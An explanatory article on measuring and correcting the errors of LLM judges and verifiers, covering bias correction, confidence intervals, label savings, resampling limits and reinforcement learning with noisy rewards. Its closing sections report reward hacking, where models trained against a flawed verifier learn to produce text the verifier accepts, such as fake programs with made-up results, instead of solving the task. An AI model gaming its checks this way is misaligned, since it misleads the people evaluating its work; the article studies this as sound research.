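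θ = (1 − *q*₀) / (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁)

Collecting the terms in θ gives another form of the equation for the pass rate:

*p* = (1 − *q*₀) + θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The judge adds a constant, here 30 percentage points, and multiplies the true rate by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, here 0.6. A real improvement of 40 points, from 50% to 90%, therefore appears as 24 points. Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

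For a pass rate of 60%, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

The same approach works for scales with more than two grades, if the analyst knows how often the judge gives each grade to outputs of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favoured the middle of a six-point scale for grading research papers. On average it gave "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to about 265. But a six-point scale has many more error rates to estimate than an accept-or-reject decision, so it needs more labelled examples, especially of the rare grades.

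### How uncertain the corrected rate is

People estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from a calibration set of outputs that both the judge and human reviewers have graded. Uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected rate.

Let *n* be the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. The approximate variance of the corrected estimate is

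[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The first term in the square brackets comes from the limited number of graded outputs, and the other two come from the limited size of the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, a standard adjustment that makes the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

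Suppose the judge accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad ones. With the error rates above, the corrected estimate is 50%, with a margin of about 10 percentage points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an estimate of 60% with a margin of 3 points, and that interval wouldn't include the true rate.

About three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so having the judge grade a million more outputs would reduce the margin only from 10 points to 9.

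Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with the same judge, 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true success rates, and the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few success rates.

The method was also tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The users' votes were treated as the truth, GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a tenth of the pairs were used for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

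#### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels on good and bad outputs aren't equally useful. If the judge's pass rate is 84% and its error rates are those above, its errors on good outputs matter most because there are so many good outputs. A rule that Lee and colleagues derive would then put about 150 of 200 labels on good outputs and 50 on bad ones. If the judge can grade unlimited outputs, this lowers the margin from 8.9 points to about 7.5. But nobody knows which outputs are good until a person has labelled them, so setting any split, even or uneven, requires a stock of outputs that people have already graded.

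#### When the correction becomes unstable

When *q*₀ + *q*₁ is close to 1, the judge accepts good and bad outputs at nearly the same rate, so its pass rate contains almost no information about θ. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies errors in the estimates.

Suppose half the outputs are good and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5. Its pass rate is 55%, and the formula correctly returns 50%. But with 100 bad outputs in the calibration set, an error of 0.05 in the estimated specificity is common. The formula returns 67% if the estimate is 0.55 and 0% if it is 0.45.

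The formula can also return an impossible value. With the better judge above, a pass rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of about −8%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 should accept 30% of outputs even if all of them are bad. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero. A clearly negative value is also a warning that the judge is behaving differently than it did on the calibration set.

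#### Why not just use the human labels?

People who label 200 outputs to calibrate a judge could instead label 200 randomly chosen outputs and report the share that are good. If the true rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points, smaller than the 9 or 10 points from the corrected judge.

The corrected judge wins only if it is fairly accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, and it can grade unlimited outputs, its estimate has the lower variance when θ lies within

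1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²))

Using the judge can be better than using human labels alone only if *q* is at least about 0.85. When *q* is 0.9, using the judge is better if the true rate θ is between 17% and 83%, and human labels alone are better outside that range.

Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Disagreement among users may explain part of the shortfall on Chatbot Arena, since no judge can predict every vote when users prefer different answers.

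### When error rates differ between systems

Many evaluations compare two systems, such as a product before and after a change. If the judge has the same error rates on both, its bias is less of a problem. Subtracting one measured pass rate from the other cancels the constant part of the bias and leaves a difference that is smaller than the true one but has the same sign.

If the judge's error rates differ between two versions, the measured change can even have the wrong sign. In an example from Schultzberg, a change raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on both versions, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 on the old version to 0.87 on the new one, perhaps because it tends to mark down the style of the new answers.

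| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

In the judge's scores, a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. The judge's errors shrink the gain to 1.7 points, and the three-point difference in sensitivity lowers the new version's score by about 1.95 points (3% of the 65% of its outputs that are good). Grading more outputs would make this wrong result look more certain.

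Applying the old version's error rates to both pass rates doesn't help, because it turns the loss of 0.25 points into a loss of 0.29. Applying the formula to each version with its own error rates recovers 63% and 65%, but people would need to label about 870 good outputs from each version to distinguish a three-point difference in sensitivity from zero at the usual 95% level.

With fewer labels, a team can bound the differences in the judge's sensitivity and specificity instead of estimating them. Schultzberg shows that the distortion is never larger than the greater of the two. If the team is confident that neither difference is more than 3 points, an observed loss of 0.25 points means that the true change lies between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2, before allowing for random error. The team can't tell whether the change helped. It would need an observed gain of more than 3 points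 to conclude from the judge's verdicts that the new version is better.

This is a serious limitation because the differences people want to measure are often this small. Developers often change a system in ways that also affect how a judge rates it, such as making its answers longer or more confident. Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts can rank models incorrectly on Chatbot Arena. Their correction, which used separate error rates for each model, improved the ranking in such cases.

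### Other ways to combine judge and human verdicts

The correction formula uses the calibration labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, the labels are also direct evidence of the success rate, but the formula doesn't use them that way.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a judge's pass rate using a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. It takes the judge's pass rate on all outputs and adds the average difference between the verdicts on the labelled sample (human minus judge). If the judge accepts 60% of all outputs, and on the labelled sample it accepts 61% while people accept 52%, the estimate is 60 − 9, or 51%. The method doesn't require the judge to be better than chance, but a poor judge makes the confidence interval wider.

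The table compares the methods when 50% of outputs are good, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, people have labelled 200 outputs, and the judge can grade an unlimited number. The last column shows the results when someone reuses those labels for a new batch in which 90% of outputs are good.

| Method | What must stay the same between labelled and other outputs | 95% margin | Estimate for the new batch |
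|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The success rate | ±6.9 points | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human and judge verdicts | ±6.0 points | 74% |
| Correction formula | Sensitivity and specificity | ±8.9 points | 90% |

PPI has the smallest margin for the original batch but is 16 points too low for the new one. The judge's reading was 10 points too high on the labelled outputs, so PPI subtracts 10 points from its reading of 84% for the new batch. That reading is actually 6 points too low, so PPI gives 74% when the true figure is 90%. The correction formula gets the new batch right because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

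Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. Calibration labels are expensive, so people collect them once and reuse them for later models with different success rates. But their argument assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while the success rate changes, and a better model may also make different mistakes. If its remaining errors are subtle, the judge's specificity will be lower than on the old model's obvious errors, and both methods will give wrong estimates. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but this helps only with differences someone thought to look for. Labelling a fresh random sample of the new model's outputs avoids the problem, and PPI is usually the better choice with such a sample.

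A third approach, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimates the success rate and both of the judge's error rates together by finding the values that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable. With few labels, the best-fitting error rates can be implausible, so the method restricts them to a range calculated from the labelled outputs. For example, if the judge rejected 8 of 10 bad outputs in the calibration set, the method restricts its estimated specificity to between about 0.60 and 0.88.

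This range is a 75% interval, so the true value will fairly often lie outside it. The method accepts the resulting bias in exchange for lower variance. Its mean squared error, which combines both, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group increased the reduction to about 30% relative to the best alternative. The reductions were largest when labels were scarcest. A 9% reduction is modest, roughly what 10% more labels would bring. The range also comes from the same few labels, so the method can't make up for a calibration set that doesn't represent the other outputs.

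### How many labels a judge can save

All these methods still need human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

If a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every output is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which outputs are good. A judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time may be only a little more informative.

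The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting of them, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. For the 90% model, a judge that errs on 10% of outputs does best if all its errors are false rejections. It then accepts 800 of 1,000 outputs, all of them good, and rejects 100 good and 100 bad ones. In this case ρ² is about 0.44, so 200 labels are worth about 360. More generally, for a model with success rate θ of at least one half, the best factor is 2θ, which never exceeds 2. If the judge's errors are split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections, the factor is only about 1.25.

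The theorem matters most for new models, which may well be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues also found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is much more accurate than the model, which can happen when the judge has a reliable reference answer or the model is weak. For example, if a judge's verdicts correlate at 0.95 with the true labels, each human label is worth about ten used without the judge.

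A judge can still be useful when it saves few labels, because people may want a verdict on each output to decide which ones to show to users or send to a reviewer. The theorem concerns only the number of labels needed to estimate an average.

### When reviewers accept more than one answer

So far we have treated the human labels as correct. Sometimes there is no single correct label, because the instructions are ambiguous or competent reviewers hold different standards. Evaluators usually take a majority vote of the reviewers and choose the judge that agrees with it most often.

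*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can select the wrong judge. The paper distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings. In a forced choice, a reviewer must pick one option, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". With a response set, the reviewer marks every option that seems reasonable, which may be both.

Suppose half the comments in a set have one clear label, and every reviewer considers both labels reasonable for the other half. When reviewers have to choose, they label these ambiguous comments "not toxic". Judge A's assessment of every comment matches the reviewers', but it labels the ambiguous ones "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B labels the ambiguous comments "not toxic", as the reviewers do, but gets a fifth of the clear ones wrong. Judge A agrees with the reviewers on 50% of comments and Judge B on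 90%. An evaluator comparing these agreement rates would choose Judge B, although only Judge B gives answers that the reviewers consider wrong.

Forced choices alone can't reveal this problem, because they don't record what else the reviewer would have accepted. To test its effects, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. They measured how often each judge's decision to allow or remove a comment matched the one the reviewers would collectively make. The judge that standard methods selected performed 34% worse than the best one.

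The 34% figure depends on an assumption, because the dataset contains only forced choices. The researchers had to assume what share of the reviewers who answered "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, the standard method chose the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it was 30%, Claude matched the reviewers' decisions on 55% of comments and Mistral Small on 84%, which appears to be the source of the 34%. At 40%, the gap was larger. The example therefore shows how much the choice of judge can depend on unrecorded information, but not how much worse standard methods usually are. A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31%.

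The remedy can be as simple as adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. Single ratings were a poor guide to collective opinion, because decisions based on one reviewer's rating differed from those based on the whole population for about 30% of items.

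### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

Without a trusted answer key, people can still ask whether a judge represents a group of reviewers as well as one of its own members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It needs at least three reviewers and between 50 and 100 examples:

1. Set one reviewer aside.
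2. For each example, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining reviewers, and how well the reviewer set aside agrees with them.
3. Calculate the share of examples on which the judge did at least as well as that reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the reviewer's share, because a human reviewer costs more. The judge wins if its share is higher than the result by a statistically significant margin.
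5. Repeat with each reviewer, adjusting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

Suppose the judge does better than one reviewer on 15 of 100 examples, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. The judge does at least as well as the reviewer on 80% of examples, and the reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, the judge needs to beat 65%, and its 80% is higher by a statistically significant margin. The judge can therefore pass despite doing slightly worse than the reviewer. This may be a sensible trade for a large, low-stakes labelling job, but people who report a pass should also report the allowance.

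Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones might do better.

The test can't show that the reviewers are right. A judge that shares their blind spots will pass more easily. The test is also easier to pass when reviewers often disagree with each other, as in Mao's astronomy pilot. A pass supports replacing one of these reviewers with the judge, but it doesn't show that either is good enough for the purpose.

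### Reliability statistics that describe the test

Statistics from educational testing can mislead when people use them to assess model judges without human labels, as Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford showed in September 2026. Exam designers have long used such statistics to calculate reliability from a single sitting of an exam, without knowing any student's true ability.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu chose which ones to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each claim. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

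Zhu then calculated KR-20, a statistic from 1937 that measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. For a checklist of *K* items,

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²)

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that meet item *j* and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that meet one item tend to meet the others too, which makes the totals vary widely.

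KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore also have scored 0.52, so the score doesn't show that this judge's reliability was mediocre. The value came mostly from how Zhu had built the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed in completeness moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

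Some kinds of error can even raise KR-20. Haiku's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which made its verdicts more consistent with one another. If the errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have been lower, at about 0.47.

Two other statistics looked more like measures of accuracy but had the same problem. With a pass mark between four and seven claims, the dependability index gave the error-free verdicts only 0.54 to 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy gave them 0.75 to 0.85. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates whether an answer would also pass on a different sample. This is useful for designing a checklist but doesn't measure whether the judge applied this one correctly.

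Zhu used one judge on an artificial task, so the 4.72% is weak evidence about judges in general. The argument against the statistics doesn't depend on that figure. With a single judge and a single prompt, the data can't separate the judge's effect from the effects of the answers and the checklist. Separating them requires either correct labels or a deliberate change to the judge, such as rewording its instructions to see which verdicts change. Rewording measures the judge's stability but can't reveal errors it makes under every wording.

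Of the four most closely related papers that Zhu examined, one treated a low reliability value as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although the value also depended on the outputs in the test. This misreading may not be common yet.

### How thermometers improved without a standard

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists calibrated thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. Some of their methods suggest ways to improve a model judge without trusted labels.

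Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer that already works. They started from their rough sense of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer gives the same reading either way. With better instruments, investigators found that the temperature of boiling water varies with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. The steam above the water was steadier, so they moved the fixed point there.

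Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air also disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested each type without assuming that any was correct, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to stop relying on mercury at high temperatures.

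Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build something better, then use the result to correct the original.

Outputs whose status is hardly in doubt can serve as fixed points for testing a judge. An evaluator can insert a known error into an answer, replace an answer with meaningless symbols, or pair a question with an unrelated paper, and count how often the judge accepts the result. Swapping the order of two answers resembles Regnault's test, because a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in at least one order. People can also work iteratively by labeling some outputs, examining the cases where the judge disagrees with them, correcting their own mistakes, clarifying the guidelines and labeling the outputs again. With better labels, they may then find errors in the judge that they missed before.

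A thermometer maker can interpolate between fixed points because air expands smoothly, but nothing similar holds for a judge, which may reject every meaningless answer and still accept a subtle error. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than agreement between thermometers. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air, but people who combine judges from different companies can't easily vary whatever causes the shared mistakes that Kohli found.

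Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that defined it without reference to any particular substance, which let them correct their air thermometers. "Quality" may not be a single quantity, and when experts disagree on principle about what a good answer must contain, making the judge more precise won't settle what it should measure. Measuring water's temperature doesn't change how it boils, but a model trained against a judge can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts.

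Iteration can therefore make a judge more consistent and remove some of its errors. But it is less able to establish a success rate without labels that people have independent reason to trust.

### What to report

Lee and colleagues note that evaluations usually report a judge's pass rate without a confidence interval. The table lists what readers need to interpret a judge-based result and gives an example using the numbers above.

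| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended and applied criteria | Whether the answer is correct; the judge compares it with a reference answer |
| Judge | Model version, full prompt, settings and number of runs |
| Raw result | 600 of 1,000 outputs accepted (60%) |
| Outputs without a usable verdict | The number, and how the analysis counts them |
| Calibration set | 100 good and 100 bad outputs, how people selected them, and which models wrote them |
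| Human labels | Who labelled the outputs, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, each with an interval, and separately for each system in a comparison |
| Corrected result | 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60% |
| Range | The tasks, languages, answer lengths and models that the calibration covers |

Separate error rates for each rubric item can be more useful than an overall figure. In Zhu's test, Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from five of the 130 checklist lines. Someone with these figures would know that the judge is too lenient and which lines to rewrite.

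The intervals should also account for how the outputs are related. Zhu's 180 answers came from only 13 questions, and answers to the same question shared a checklist and often the same errors. Treating the answers as 180 independent observations would have made the intervals too narrow, so Zhu calculated them by resampling whole questions.

A judge's failures to give a usable verdict can matter more than the errors people measure. With a pass mark of five claims, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8% of the 180 answers for which it gave a usable verdict. Counting the other 30 as wrong decisions lowers this to 79.5% of all 210. Counting them as rejections, as many automatic systems would, gives 85.2%.

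A team without human labels can still publish the raw pass rate, the results of tests with planted errors, and the share of verdicts that change when someone rewords the prompt. It should describe the pass rate as the share of outputs the judge accepted, because it can't estimate how many were good without labels.

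## Choosing and training outputs with an imperfect verifier

When people use tests or a judge only to measure a model, they can estimate the verifier's errors and correct the score. The errors do more harm when people keep only the outputs that pass, or train the model to produce outputs that pass. Both procedures favour whatever the verifier accepts, including bad outputs.

### Resampling until something passes

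The simplest way to select outputs is resampling. A program samples answers from a model one at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts.

Suppose 10% of the model's attempts at a task are right, and the verifier accepts all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, about 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones pass, so about 53% of accepted answers are right. This percentage is the verifier's precision on the task, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If only 1% of attempts are right, about ten wrong answers pass for every right one, and precision is 9%.

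More attempts do make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. If an attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a*, and accepted at all with probability *s*, then the chance of returning a right answer within *N* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is precision, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. In the example with a 10% solve rate, *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.19. The second column of the table shows how often a perfect verifier would have a right answer to choose.

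| Attempts allowed | At least one would be right | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 50 | 99% | 53% | 47% | 0% |

With a few attempts, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. With 50, at least one answer is nearly always right, but the program returns a wrong one almost half the time.

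Other ways of choosing an answer can have the same problem. In data that Iyengar analysed, a small Llama model made thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition problems. At least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

### Why weak models can't resample their way to the top

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this ceiling to argue that unlimited attempts often can't make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. Repeated attempts can raise the weak model's accuracy at most to its precision, so it can't match a strong model that is right more often than that on a single attempt.

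Experiments on HumanEval and MBPP tested the argument, using the original tests as the verifier and the much larger EvalPlus test sets to judge correctness. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger sets. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

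The share of wrong answers among those returned also grew with the number of attempts. Precision on any single task is fixed, but easy tasks finish early, so the answers added by later attempts come mostly from hard tasks, where they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model solves half its tasks 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with the same verifier as above. With one attempt per task, 77% of the returned answers are right, because most come from easy tasks. That falls to 50% with unlimited attempts, because every hard task then returns an answer too.

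The extra answers can therefore do more harm than good. If a wrong answer subtracts as much value as a right one adds, three attempts per task work best in this example. Unlimited attempts give almost no net benefit, because the losses on hard tasks nearly cancel the gains on easy ones.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval with up to 200 attempts per task. When they set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. If the harm is great enough, the best number is zero. When the harm was small, the best number was much higher for some models. Nobody knows the true ratio of harm to benefit for most uses. The experiments covered only short programs and human-written tests, which the researchers assumed never reject correct code.

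### When more attempts or more checks help

Later results qualify this argument, but the ceiling remains. Iyengar proved that if a verifier accepts every right answer, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts multiplied by the false-acceptance rate. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, for example, the success rate after 20 attempts is at most 2 percentage points lower than with a perfect verifier. A few attempts with a strict verifier can therefore be worthwhile, even though thousands would be wasteful.

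Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve. Both trends can hold at once. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, 17% of its passing programs are wrong, while if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

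Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, so people can adjust the score an output needs to pass. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers from a larger Llama model more often than from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. Ordinary tests return only pass or fail, so they have no threshold to adjust.

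The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. Discarding every patch that a model judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method uses a labelled sample to plan how much to generate and how strictly to check. Its plans used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a compatible mathematical result, that the loss from selection depends both on how often the generator produces good outputs and on the verifier's trade-off between accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones.

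Taking a majority of several judge verdicts helps on some tasks and not on others. Iyengar compared one verdict, from a judge picked at random out of eight models, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra verdicts mostly repeated the mistake.

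Extra verdicts lower precision exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Across all the MATH-500 answers, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03.

### How verdicts become rewards

Resampling leaves the model as it was. Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts to change it. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

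1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually also rescales the result.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose one of four answers is right and the verifier makes no mistakes. Before any rescaling, the right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, both accepted answers get 0.5, so training encourages the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If all four answers receive the same reward, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

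An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on its wording, format or anything else. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.5, instead of the 1 that a perfect verifier would give. In general, this difference is

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

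In the example, wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and right answers earn 0.5 more. Subtracting the group's average removes the 0.2 that all answers share, leaving the true learning signal multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). A judge's errors shrink a real difference between two pass rates by the same factor.

Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for training. When J is positive, the model should still learn, but more slowly. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. When J is negative, wrong answers get more reward than right ones, so the model gets worse.

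Even when a verifier's errors are random, J doesn't fully determine the final score. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, the final score was 20.8 with a perfect verifier. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

### Training with random errors

In *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers in this kind of training. They concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but that false acceptances the model can learn to produce are much more dangerous, because they can stop improvement early or destroy abilities the model already had.

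In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of random reward errors. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a randomly chosen 40% of them, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

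Learning was possible with 40% of rewards reversed because J was still positive (1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2). The signal was weak but favored correct outputs. At 50%, J was zero, and training failed.

The theory doesn't explain why other models tolerated noise less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi, although J was still 0.4. Findings also differ on whether it is worse to reverse the rewards for whole problems or for single answers. Lv and colleagues expected errors on single answers to have little effect on the final result. But Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which reversing 10% of the rewards for single answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole problems lowered it by less than 2.

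A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests another reason to be careful with the 40% result. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in mathematical reasoning, without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.2%, almost as high as with correct rewards, before its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit. The model could apparently already solve many of the problems, and training only had to bring out a suitable way of writing.

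The model may also have seen some of the problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In another study, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, so a high score after noisy training on this benchmark is weak evidence that bad feedback does little harm.

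### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task for which a program can generate unlimited new problems with correct answers. They introduced one kind of verifier error at a time. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

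| Verifier's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
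| Accepts anything containing a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random verifier errors did fairly little damage to the Qwen model, but OLMo lost more than 13 points when the verifier rejected half its right answers. The claim that such errors mostly slow learning therefore has exceptions, at least within this experiment's 500 training steps. Longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

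The two words had very different effects because they brought different habits with them. A model can open with a polite word and still do the arithmetic properly. Once nearly all its answers contained the word, the verifier accepted them all, so training no longer improved accuracy. With the programming word, the models began writing something that looked like a program and then making up its result. Training rewarded this, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic.

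Egashira and colleagues checked this explanation by training about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase, they calculated whether, before training, answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with worse answers caused collapse, and phrases that went with better answers caused a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers mostly disappeared before the model could learn to exploit them.

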